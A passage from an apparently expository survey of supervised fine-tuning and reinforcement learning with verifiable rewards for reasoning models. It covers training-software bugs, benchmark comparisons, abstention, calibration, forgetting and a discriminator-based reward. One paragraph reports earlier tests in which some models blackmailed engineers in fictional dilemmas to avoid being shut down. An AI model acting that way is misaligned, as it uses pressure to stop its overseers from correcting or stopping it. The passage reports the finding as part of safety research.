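Limozin and colleagues found the bugs in software that many researchers use for SFT. Because a batch of long solutions rarely fits into GPU memory at once, training software divides it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and updates the model once. To free more memory, the DeepSpeed library can also move the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, to the CPU.

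In September 2024, a change to DeepSpeed broke how it combines gradients from micro-batches. The GPUs still computed every gradient correctly, but the code copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimizer. If a batch of 64 solutions was split into four micro-batches of 16, each update used only the first 16 solutions. Training ran without an error message, so the fault was easy to miss. It also affected frameworks that use DeepSpeed, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

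The other bug concerned how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. If part $b$ of a batch has $n_b$ response tokens with a total loss of $S_b$, the correct average is on the left and the one OpenRLHF computed is on the right:

$$\frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

The two formulas agree only if every part has the same number of tokens. If one part has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, the formula on the right gives each token in the shorter part four times as much weight. Pre-training software can safely use that formula because it packs text into equal-length pieces, but demonstrations vary a lot in length.

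Limozin and colleagues measured how much each bug lowered accuracy by fixing the two separately and together. SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the faulty software averaged 48.3 percent across five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Correcting the loss average raised this to 49.1, correcting the optimizer raised it to 53.4, and correcting both raised it to 54.0. A separate framework, verl, reached 53.8 without either of the OpenRLHF fixes, which is good evidence that the corrected software works as intended.

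The optimizer bug was especially misleading because it affected only one side of the comparisons. Yan and colleagues trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed but built LUFFY in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. Huang and colleagues took their SFT baseline for Prefix-RFT from the LUFFY paper. Ma and colleagues used Llama-Factory for ReLIFT's baseline but haven't released the exact settings. The HPT paper gives too little detail to tell whether the bug affected its baseline.

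SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, which is that Fu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower than Yan and colleagues did, and a larger batch. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with those settings, it averaged 48.3 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the better-tuned version.

### The corrected comparison

All the methods in the next table learned from the same 46,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The Qwen mathematics column shows averages over six benchmarks, and the Llama column shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The column for other subjects shows averages over ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Most scores for mixed methods come from the papers that proposed those methods. Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT to get its Qwen mathematics score, and ran both LUFFY and ReLIFT to get their Llama scores.

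| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | not tested |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 59.5 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

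On mathematics, the pipeline scores 3.8 points higher than the best mixed method with Qwen and 22.2 points higher with Llama. Its scores are averages over three complete runs, which varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Even SFT alone matches or beats most of the mixed methods with Qwen and beats all of them with Llama.

Llama had seen little mathematical reasoning during pre-training, so most of its early rollouts failed. After SFT, it began reinforcement learning with about 60 percent of its rollouts correct. LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30 percent in 500 steps. Besides LUFFY's low learning rate, the smaller amount of imitation probably explains much of this gap. The SFT stage went through the demonstrations three times, while LUFFY's 500 steps covered them only about 1.4 times.

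The pipeline's best scores also took more compute than LUFFY or ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues estimate LUFFY's training at 66 exaFLOPs and ReLIFT's at 88. They don't give a figure for the full pipeline, but by the same method it comes to roughly 145, so the 50-step version is the fairer comparison. It took 36 exaFLOPs, including 24 for SFT, and still scored 2.4 points higher than SRFT in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold for this shorter run.

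SRFT has the highest average outside mathematics, 62.5 percent compared with the pipeline's 59.9. Its lead is largest on GPQA Diamond, 46.4 to 40.6. Limozin and colleagues took the SRFT scores from its paper and did not repeat the training, so differences in how the two teams ran their tests could explain part of the gap. The result is still the best evidence in this comparison that mixing the two methods can preserve ability outside mathematics that is lost when they are applied in separate stages.

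The bugs also do not affect the mixed methods' advantage over reinforcement learning alone, because that comparison involves no SFT baseline. Fu and colleagues report that SRFT beat reinforcement learning without SFT by 9.0 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Demonstrations evidently help, but researchers disagree about when to use them.

A developer could also use a mixed method as the second stage, after proper SFT. Limozin and colleagues did not test this and acknowledge that it might improve on their pipeline. Ding and colleagues came closer by starting several methods from a model that had already completed SFT. Ordinary reinforcement learning did best, and SRFT did not converge stably. But their SFT stage was unusually long, so the model may have had little left to learn from demonstrations.

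### Many more demonstrations

Ding and colleagues also asked how far each method can go with Qwen2.5-7B, regardless of compute. Pure reinforcement learning and the stable mixed methods improved faster at first. They reached about 71.5 percent within 25 exaFLOPs, when SFT was at 69.8. They then leveled off, while SFT continued to improve:

| Training | Average accuracy | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
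| LUFFY | 72.7 | fitted ceiling |
| RL alone | 74.3 | fitted ceiling |
| SFT | 76.9 | measured |
| SFT-then-RL | 78.1 | measured |

Comparing measured scores with fitted ceilings favors the methods with the ceilings, but SFT and the pipeline came out ahead anyway.

However, they had much more data. SFT used all 889,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, while reinforcement learning and the mixed methods used a subset of 37,000 problems. Ding and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that most runs stopped improving or became unstable within one pass through the subset, and that preliminary runs on the full set went worse. The table therefore shows that SFT can make use of a very large collection of demonstrations, but not that separate stages are better than mixing when both methods have the same data.

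The ranking of the mixed methods also depended on the starting model. HPT did better than the other reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra mathematical pre-training, but worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama3.2-3B, reinforcement learning alone reached 3.0 percent, LUFFY 8.5 and HPT 12.2, while SFT on 1,000 solutions reached 24.2. The pipeline's advantage here can't come from having more demonstrations, since the mixed methods had 37 times as many.

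SFT on the full set raised Llama3.2-3B's accuracy to 67.7 percent. Reinforcement learning then added between 1.0 and 2.7 points, depending on the algorithm, and added 1.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. These gains are much smaller than the 4.8 and 9.8 points that Limozin and colleagues measured after SFT on 46,000 solutions, which is consistent with the loss of plasticity during longer SFT.

### When reinforcement learning adds almost nothing

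Sagtani and Garg (2026) describe an extreme case in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They built a benchmark of faulty settings and logs from AI training jobs. The model has to diagnose the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program scores each part of the answer separately, so a response can earn partial credit. The program that generated the tasks also supplied the 1,200 correct answers for SFT, so no person or language model wrote them.

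In a pilot run, SFT nearly solved the benchmark and 15 steps of reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Sagtani and Garg then changed their question to what reinforcement learning adds after SFT. Before starting the main experiment, they wrote down which comparisons they would make and how they would describe small effects. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with new wording and variants |
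|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 steps of RL | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then 60 steps of RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the types of hard task chosen in advance, the gain from adding reinforcement learning was 0.22 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the tasks with new wording and variants, it was 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is statistically distinguishable from zero but would hardly justify another training stage.

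Sagtani and Garg suggest that SFT left mostly systematic errors, which GRPO can't easily correct. Suppose a task has four parts of equal value and the model always gets the same one wrong. Every rollout then scores 0.75, so the task gives GRPO no training signal. If the model got that part right in half of its rollouts, GRPO could reinforce those.

The SFT model failed to fully solve 160 hard tasks, and on 95 of them it got the same score in all three test attempts, which fits this account. But different mistakes can earn the same partial credit, and eight rollouts might not all score the same even when three attempts do. Sagtani and Garg present the explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing it on tasks where the remaining errors vary between attempts.

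Sagtani and Garg's reinforcement-learning stage was also very small, with 60 steps and 7,680 rollouts. Limozin and colleagues gained 3.4 points in 50 steps, so 60 steps aren't necessarily too few, but they used 51,200 rollouts and a learning rate five times higher. Sagtani and Garg trained one small model once, on one family of artificial tasks, with flawless demonstrations. Their result shows that reinforcement learning may add little under those conditions, but a longer run or poorer demonstrations could easily change it.

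### Later mixed methods

New mixed methods have continued to appear since the bugs were found. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the opening of a DeepSeek-R1 solution, as Prefix-RFT does, but trains on the complete demonstration if the model's continuation leads to a wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the same 46,000 problems, MOER averaged 49.1 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues list SFT at 44.1 percent and SFT-then-RL at 48.2, far below the 52.2 and 57.0 that Limozin and colleagues report for the same two methods.

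The MOER paper does not cite Limozin and colleagues or explain the difference. Its averages for reinforcement learning alone (45.5) and for a weighted sum of the two losses (40.1) are the same as those Yan and colleagues published in 2025. The two baselines with an SFT stage may therefore come from the same source, in which case they include the optimizer bug. MOER may well improve on other mixed methods, but its small lead over the pipeline is not good evidence that mixing works better.

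Zhong and colleagues' reruns of older methods also show how much these scores can vary between teams. LUFFY averaged 48.4 percent, between its original score and the lower one from Limozin and colleagues' rerun. Prefix-RFT scored 44.3, compared with 51.8 in its own paper. With differences this large, a lead of a point or two in a table compiled from several papers is little evidence that one method is better.

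Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, ran their own comparison on Qwen3-1.7B. Their method, CBPO, stores demonstrations and rollouts together and trains the model to give each response $y$ a particular log-probability:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here $r$ is the verifier's reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward affects the target, and $Z$ is a constant that normalizes the probabilities for each problem. The target does not depend on the source of the response, so CBPO can reuse old rollouts and also learn from incorrect demonstrations. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the demonstrations.

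CBPO averaged 44.6 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.8 for SFT alone, 41.4 for reinforcement learning alone and about 42.2 for SFT-then-RL. All the methods had the same number of training steps, so SFT-then-RL had to split its steps, with 2.6 steps of reinforcement learning for each step of SFT. More SFT might have raised its score.

The margins may also be less certain than they look. Cheng and colleagues report that CBPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 had a standard deviation of 0.06 points across five training runs, which is about half a response out of 960. Random sampling of the responses alone should cause much more variation than that.

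In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mix demonstrations into both pre-training and reinforcement learning. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on reasoning puzzles with program-generated solutions. For the same total compute, mixing gave higher accuracy than training in separate stages, whether the model had one attempt at each puzzle or 16. This tests mixing more directly than most studies do, because the team used the same software and data for both versions. The advantage may not hold for a model thousands of times larger.

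### Other tasks and human demonstrations

There is less evidence from outside mathematics. In a study of agents, *ACLArena* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on search tasks without prior SFT made the model produce fewer valid responses and hit the length limit more often. When SFT came first, it taught the model the format and the available actions, and reinforcement learning then provided most of the improvement. Agents may need the SFT stage more than mathematics models do, since an agent that can't call its tools correctly never gets far enough to earn a reward.

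Zhong and colleagues tested MOER on programming and on a 14-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, they compared it only with LUFFY and ReLIFT, so the experiment doesn't show how a well-trained SFT-then-RL pipeline would do at that size. Limozin and colleagues did not test programming, agents or models above 8 billion parameters.

None of these comparisons between the pipeline and mixed methods used solutions written by people. DeepSeek-R1 or a model trained on its output generated most of the demonstrations, and programs generated the rest. The source matters because the pipeline's lead depends on how well SFT works by itself. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.2 percent before reinforcement learning began.

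SFT usually works less well with human-written solutions, so the pipeline's lead might not carry over to them. Testing that would require running the corrected pipeline and the mixed methods on the same human solutions.

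## Effects on style, helpfulness, honesty and variety

A model can gain ten points on mathematics but stop saying when a question has no answer, and an accuracy table would show only the gain. Researchers have measured several such changes after SFT alone and after RLVR alone, but less often after both in sequence. Models, rather than people, wrote most of the demonstrations in this research.

### Questions without an answer

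In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that four models refused unanswerable problems less often after reinforcement learning. For example, one competition problem asks which number was erased from a set of consecutive integers beginning with 1. Without the words "beginning with 1", it has no single answer. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, and every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems labeled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent before training and 8 percent after. Refusals also fell in the other three models and on two other test sets.

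The reward probably explains the fall. A refusal gets zero reward, just like a wrong answer, so in a GRPO group with two correct rollouts out of eight, either would get an advantage of −0.58. Every training problem had an answer, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of success had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

To repair this, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some training problems so that they no longer had an answer. They replaced 10 percent of the training set with these problems and rewarded the model for refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then changed as follows:

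| Test | Ordinary RLVR | With 10 percent unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, refused (%) | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions, refused (%) | 9 | 99 |
| GSM8K, correct (%) | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500, correct (%) | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023, correct (%) | 57 | 50 |

Two other models of similar size improved about as much. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's refusal rate barely rose until unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of its training set.

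The test behind the 99 percent score on factual questions contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100 percent. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, so they would not have noticed if the model had also begun refusing factual questions it could answer.

The reward also encourages the model to give up on hard problems. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability $q$, and would otherwise solve it with probability $s$. Refusing earns $q$ on average and answering earns $(1-q)s$, so refusing pays better when

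$$q > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If the model solves such problems 90 percent of the time, it should refuse only when $q$ is above 47 percent, but if it solves them 10 percent of the time, that threshold drops to 9 percent. The results fit this, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 8 to 17 percent of its correct answers on the three sets that were hardest for it, compared with 0 to 6 percent on GSM8K and MATH-500.

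### Whether taught caution survives RLVR

Shi and colleagues added a reward for refusing but did not add demonstrations of refusal. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on demonstrations in *AbstentionBench*, which tests the *Tulu 3* models after each stage of training: SFT on a mixture of human-written and model-written responses, then training on preferences, then RLVR. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, for example by asking for the missing detail.

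SFT and preference training mostly raised this share, and RLVR then lowered it. The 70-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern as the 8-billion ones. *Tulu 3* used a KL penalty during RLVR, but this evidently didn't preserve all of the caution the model had learned. However, SFT sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, perhaps because the demonstrations included few such questions.

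This is close to a direct test of whether taught behavior survives RLVR, because it follows the same model from one stage to the next. However, it covers only one training recipe, and a language model judged the responses. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of a sample. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a real drop of 10 points would appear as 7.6, so its errors would be more likely to understate a change than to create one.

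Other taught behavior has also faded during RLVR. In the JetBrains pipeline, harmful responses became more common, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model began to mix languages despite its cold start. But DeepSeek-R1's score for following formatting instructions stayed steady through its first round of reinforcement learning. One possible explanation is that RLVR weakens behavior that reduces reward, such as declining to answer, faster than behavior that doesn't. The JetBrains result doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the reinforcement-learning data had no safety category.

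*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far trained behavior carries over to new situations. In earlier Anthropic tests, some models placed in fictional ethical dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut their own misbehavior on one such test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test improved their test score but not their results on separate audits. Transfer to new situations is different from survival through RLVR, but these results suggest that the choice of demonstrations affects how firmly a model learns a behavior.

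### Confident errors

When a model stops refusing, it may answer more questions correctly and more of them wrongly. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, collect evidence of such side effects, including the fall in refusals that Shi and colleagues found, and add measurements of their own. They counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy on questions that all models of the same size had attempted. They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups $b$ by confidence and averages the gap:

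$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in a group and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model is 80 percent confident in every answer and 17 percent of its answers are right, its ECE is 0.63.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
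| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

SFT on reasoning traces nearly eliminated unanswered questions, just as reinforcement learning did, and calibration got slightly worse. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models fine-tuned on other models' reasoning traces abstained an average of 24 percent less than their starting models. The drop in abstention therefore isn't specific to RLVR, and demonstrations that always end in a definite answer can teach a model to always give one.

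DeepSeek-R1, which combines SFT with reinforcement learning, improved in both accuracy and calibration. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, which compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All four models trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning improved on both sets, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone lost 5.6 to 29.9 points on TriviaQA. The five trained with SFT alone, mostly on DeepSeek-R1's output, lost an average of 0.4 to 9.6 points across the two sets.

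These results do not establish that the combination protects factual accuracy. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that the models differ in data, rewards and optimization as well as in their training stages. The four that improved are companies' main models, and DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations included factual questions. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which tests whether reasoning before answering helps, not what effect a training stage has.

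By contrast, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), by Li and Ng, found far more hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or SFT on long reasoning traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites that paper as evidence that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT, but treats the question as open. Settling it would require training runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same data, with and without each stage.

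### Following instructions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a controlled comparison, though without a combined run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, using either GRPO or SFT on correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. They then tested the models on other subjects:

| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
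|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

SFT lowered the model's IFEval score by 27 points, while reinforcement learning preserved it. Long reasoning traces can't be the whole cause, because SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers without long reasoning produced almost the same score, 41.4. The HaluEval result probably reflects format more than knowledge. The test requires yes-or-no judgments, so guessing would earn about 50 percent, and a model that scores 2.3 percent must mostly be giving answers that the scoring program doesn't recognize.

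*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives examples of such losses. Fine-tuning raised a mathematics model's accuracy from 40.6 to 65.0 percent, but the model used a capital R in its solution to one polynomial problem where the instructions required lower case. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to answer questions about nutrition, was supposed to acknowledge when a query wasn't about food. It did so 99.6 percent of the time before SFT and 10.7 percent after.

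RLVR can also make a model worse at following instructions, especially in long responses, according to studies that Tu and colleagues review. A program can easily check many instructions, such as a word limit, so developers can reward compliance directly, but many training runs leave it out of the reward. Tu and colleagues cite IFBench, a test with 58 kinds of constraint. Its developers found that models overfit to the few constraints they train on, but that RLVR can improve compliance with new ones.

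### Why SFT forgets more

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why SFT damages earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. DeepSeek-R1 generated the demonstrations for mathematics and GPT-4o those for chemistry. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty. A gentle SFT run may preserve earlier abilities only because it teaches the model little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept their scores on six other benchmarks almost unchanged, while the SFT models' scores fell. SFT showed the same trade-off on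 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

The KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small experiment with images. Changes to the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence low. Suppose a model writes one correct response 30 percent of the time, another correct response 10 percent of the time, and wrong responses otherwise. Discarding the wrong responses leaves the two correct ones at 75 and 25 percent. Of all policies that are always correct, this one is closest to the original, with a divergence of −log 0.4, or 0.92. If every demonstration uses the rarer response, SFT pushes the model towards always using it, which would also make the model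 fully accurate but at a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the closest correct policy. Their theorem uses the divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor, but in the image experiment the theorem's direction predicted nearly as well (93 percent).

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text and lowers the probability of wrong responses. Either difference might matter here. To separate them, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of reinforcement learning that learns only from correct responses and a version of offline training that includes wrong examples. The first behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT, so training on the model's own text makes the difference.

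SFT can also avoid much of the forgetting if its demonstrations are close to what the model would write. In the image experiment, the network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning when it trained on labels that the researchers had computed to be as close as possible to the original network's own choices. SFT on the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Human-written solutions tend to be improbable under a model, so they would presumably cause more forgetting than most model-written ones, but these experiments did not include any.

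*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the match between the model writing the demonstrations and the model trained on them had a similar effect. SFT on demonstrations by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B, which is from a different family, than in Qwen3-14B-Base. The Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more to forget.

### When SFT improves unfamiliar tasks

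After SFT on mathematics alone, Huan and colleagues' model got worse at some tasks but gained 13 points on GPQA and 58 on ACPBench, where it beat reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues also found large gains on science questions after SFT from a base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen model trained with SFT scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the models trained with reinforcement learning. Training on long reasoning traces seems to build habits that help with other reasoning problems, even when it hurts instruction following.

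*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance outside the training subject can dip and then recover as SFT continues, so a model may seem not to generalize if training stops early. Training on long reasoning traces from a simple arithmetic game improved performance in several other fields. However, low-quality data hurt performance, and weaker models learned to produce long traces without learning the reasoning in them.

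Longer training can also reverse the gains. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked SFT on an arithmetic game and tested the model on unfamiliar versions of it. The model had learned the format by checkpoint 50, and its arithmetic improved until checkpoint 140. After that, it adapted too closely to the rules of the training game and did worse on the unfamiliar versions. Reinforcement learning repaired some of this damage, but an earlier SFT checkpoint always beat the model trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning.

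### Rewarding chat with a preference model

RLVR on mathematics does little to improve conversation. *Language Models That Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that models trained this way lag behind ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a set of requests from real users. The paper's method keeps the reasoning trace but replaces the verifier with a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 6,000 responses and reasoning traces generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran GRPO on 7,500 prompts from real conversations. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

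| Benchmark | Llama, before | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT then RL | Qwen, before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | −7.0 | 14.3 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 46.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1 | 34.5 | 58.7 | 37.1 | 33.7 | 50.5 |
| Creative writing | 55.0 | 78.7 | 84.3 | 49.8 | 71.0 | 75.6 |
| IFBench | 23.8 | 24.8 | 22.1 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 70.0 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 75.4 | 60.5 | 71.5 |

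Most of the improvement in chat came from reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement in creative writing came from imitating Gemini, and it remained after reinforcement learning. Qwen's general knowledge score fell 15 points during SFT, and reinforcement learning restored 11 of them. Both Qwen and Llama finished worse at following IFBench's instructions than they started. Most of Qwen's decline happened during SFT, and most of Llama's happened during reinforcement learning.

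The reasoning also helped. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated both stages without the reasoning traces, the WildBench score fell by about 8 points to 42.0 for Llama and by about 9 points to 37.4 for Qwen. The SFT stage mattered more for the base version of Llama, which scored 38.1 with it and 7.2 without it, than for the base version of Qwen, which scored 31.0 with it and 22.2 without it.

### How far to trust the judges

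Language models scored the chat and creative-writing benchmarks in that table, and such judges often favor long, heavily formatted responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this preference partly to human raters, who tend to find longer answers more thorough or trustworthy when comparing them quickly. A reward model learns the preference from their ratings, and the policy learns it from the reward model. If the judge has the same bias, scores rise even if the answers are no more useful.

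AlpacaEval and WildBench correct for length, the simplest way to exploit an automatic judge, but not for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. The textbook warns that preference training has often raised scores from automatic judges without a proportional gain on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. However, length isn't always padding. Starling Beta, a 2024 model, gave longer answers after preference training and also climbed ten places in the Arena.

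Small differences between judge scores are especially unreliable because, according to Tu and colleagues, changing the random seed or the order of the options can move a score by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend scoring the same responses under several versions of the judge's instructions and publishing the spread. Bhaskar and colleagues' gains of 17 to 36 points over the SFT stage on WildBench and AlpacaEval are probably too large for such noise to explain, but they could still partly reflect formatting. Showing people the same content in plain and formatted versions would help to show how much formatting contributes.

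### Readable reasoning and varied wording

There is much less evidence on readability. Researchers usually measure it by counting features a program can recognize, such as language mixing in DeepSeek's experiments or the words "wait" and "hmm" in JetBrains'. A low count rules out one kind of unreadable text but doesn't show that a person could follow the argument.

Another approach is to check whether a model's reasoning matches its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often give a definite answer after a trace that expresses doubt, so a reader who sees only the answer would miss the doubt. Yao and colleagues also found answers that didn't follow from the trace, which might mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer. These mismatches were less common in models that had supervised fine-tuning first than in models trained with reinforcement learning alone,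 but the models also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues identified the tokens whose rank among the model's choices shifted most from the base model after each kind of training. After reinforcement learning, these were mainly logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while after SFT they included many kinds of words, some of them irrelevant to the problem. SFT therefore replaced more of the model's original style, which is useful if the demonstrations have the style a developer wants.

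A change of style is different from a loss of variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* argues from a simplified model that reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to correct answers, while SFT strengthens only those in the demonstrations. In the earlier example with two correct responses, the closest correct policy likewise keeps both, at 75 and 25 percent. But Tu and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning made a model's outputs converge towards a single format from its pre-training data.

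The size of each update helps explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem assumes that each update nearly reaches the best fit. With ordinary small steps, if each response has its own logit, each step raises a correct response's logit in proportion to its probability times the current error rate. That product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common response and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one, so the common response's lead grows. When only 1 percent of responses are wrong, the common response makes up about 95 percent of the output and the rare one about 4 percent. A language model's responses share parameters, so the real numbers would differ, but a verifier that accepts both responses does not stop the rarer one from disappearing.

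SFT can reduce variety too, as it did when Liu and colleagues repeated the same mathematics demonstrations for 32 epochs. SFT on varied demonstrations with fewer repetitions can instead teach the model several ways to write a correct response. RLVR then rewards those responses equally, so keeping the less common ones requires something else in the training objective.

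## Rewarding correct answers that resemble human work

RLVR gives a one-line patch and a full rewrite the same reward if both pass the tests. Damani and colleagues change this reward in verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), where a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell human work from the policy's. A response that passes the verifier gets a higher reward if the discriminator rates it as likely to be human work, and a response that fails gets none.

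The policy trains only on its own rollouts, and the demonstrations affect it only through the discriminator's scores. VARL therefore avoids the large updates that SFT makes on improbable tokens, but it can reinforce human-like responses only if the policy already produces them occasionally.

The idea of training a generator against a discriminator dates from 2014, when researchers used it to generate images. Several methods for language models replace the verifier with a discriminator, while VARL uses both. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also uses both, but its discriminator evaluates the rigor and accuracy of the reasoning rather than its resemblance to human work.

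### Multiplying the two scores

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\; D\big(\phi(y), x\big)$$

where $v$ is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the work is human. The feature map $\phi$ selects or summarizes the part of the response that the discriminator receives.

The table shows three attempts to repair the faulty loop, with made-up discriminator scores. The last column shows what the reward would be if VARL added the two scores instead of multiplying them.

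| Patch | Verifier | Discriminator | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line fix with `n + 1` | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Complete rewrite that works | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| One-line change to `n + 2` | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

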